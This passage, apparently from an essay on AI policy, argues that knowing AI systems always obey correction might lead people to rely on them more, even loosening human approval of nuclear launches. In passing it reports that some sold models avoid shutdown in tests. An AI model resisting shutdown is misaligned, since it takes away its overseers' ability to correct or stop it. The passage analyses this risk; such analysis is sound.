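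This effect requires people to *know* that the systems are obedient. If they still feared resistance, they would have no new reason to rely on AI. Even if they knew, they might learn from small faults before relying on AI more heavily.

It's also unclear how much the fear that AI will resist correction restrains anyone now. Companies already sell models that avoid shutdown in some tests, and competition gives them a reason to expand whether or not they trust their systems. Assuming that systems never resist would probably change behavior least in ordinary business and most in the few areas where governments still insist on human control, such as nuclear weapons. A government that knew its AI would always stop on command might see less need for a person to approve each launch.
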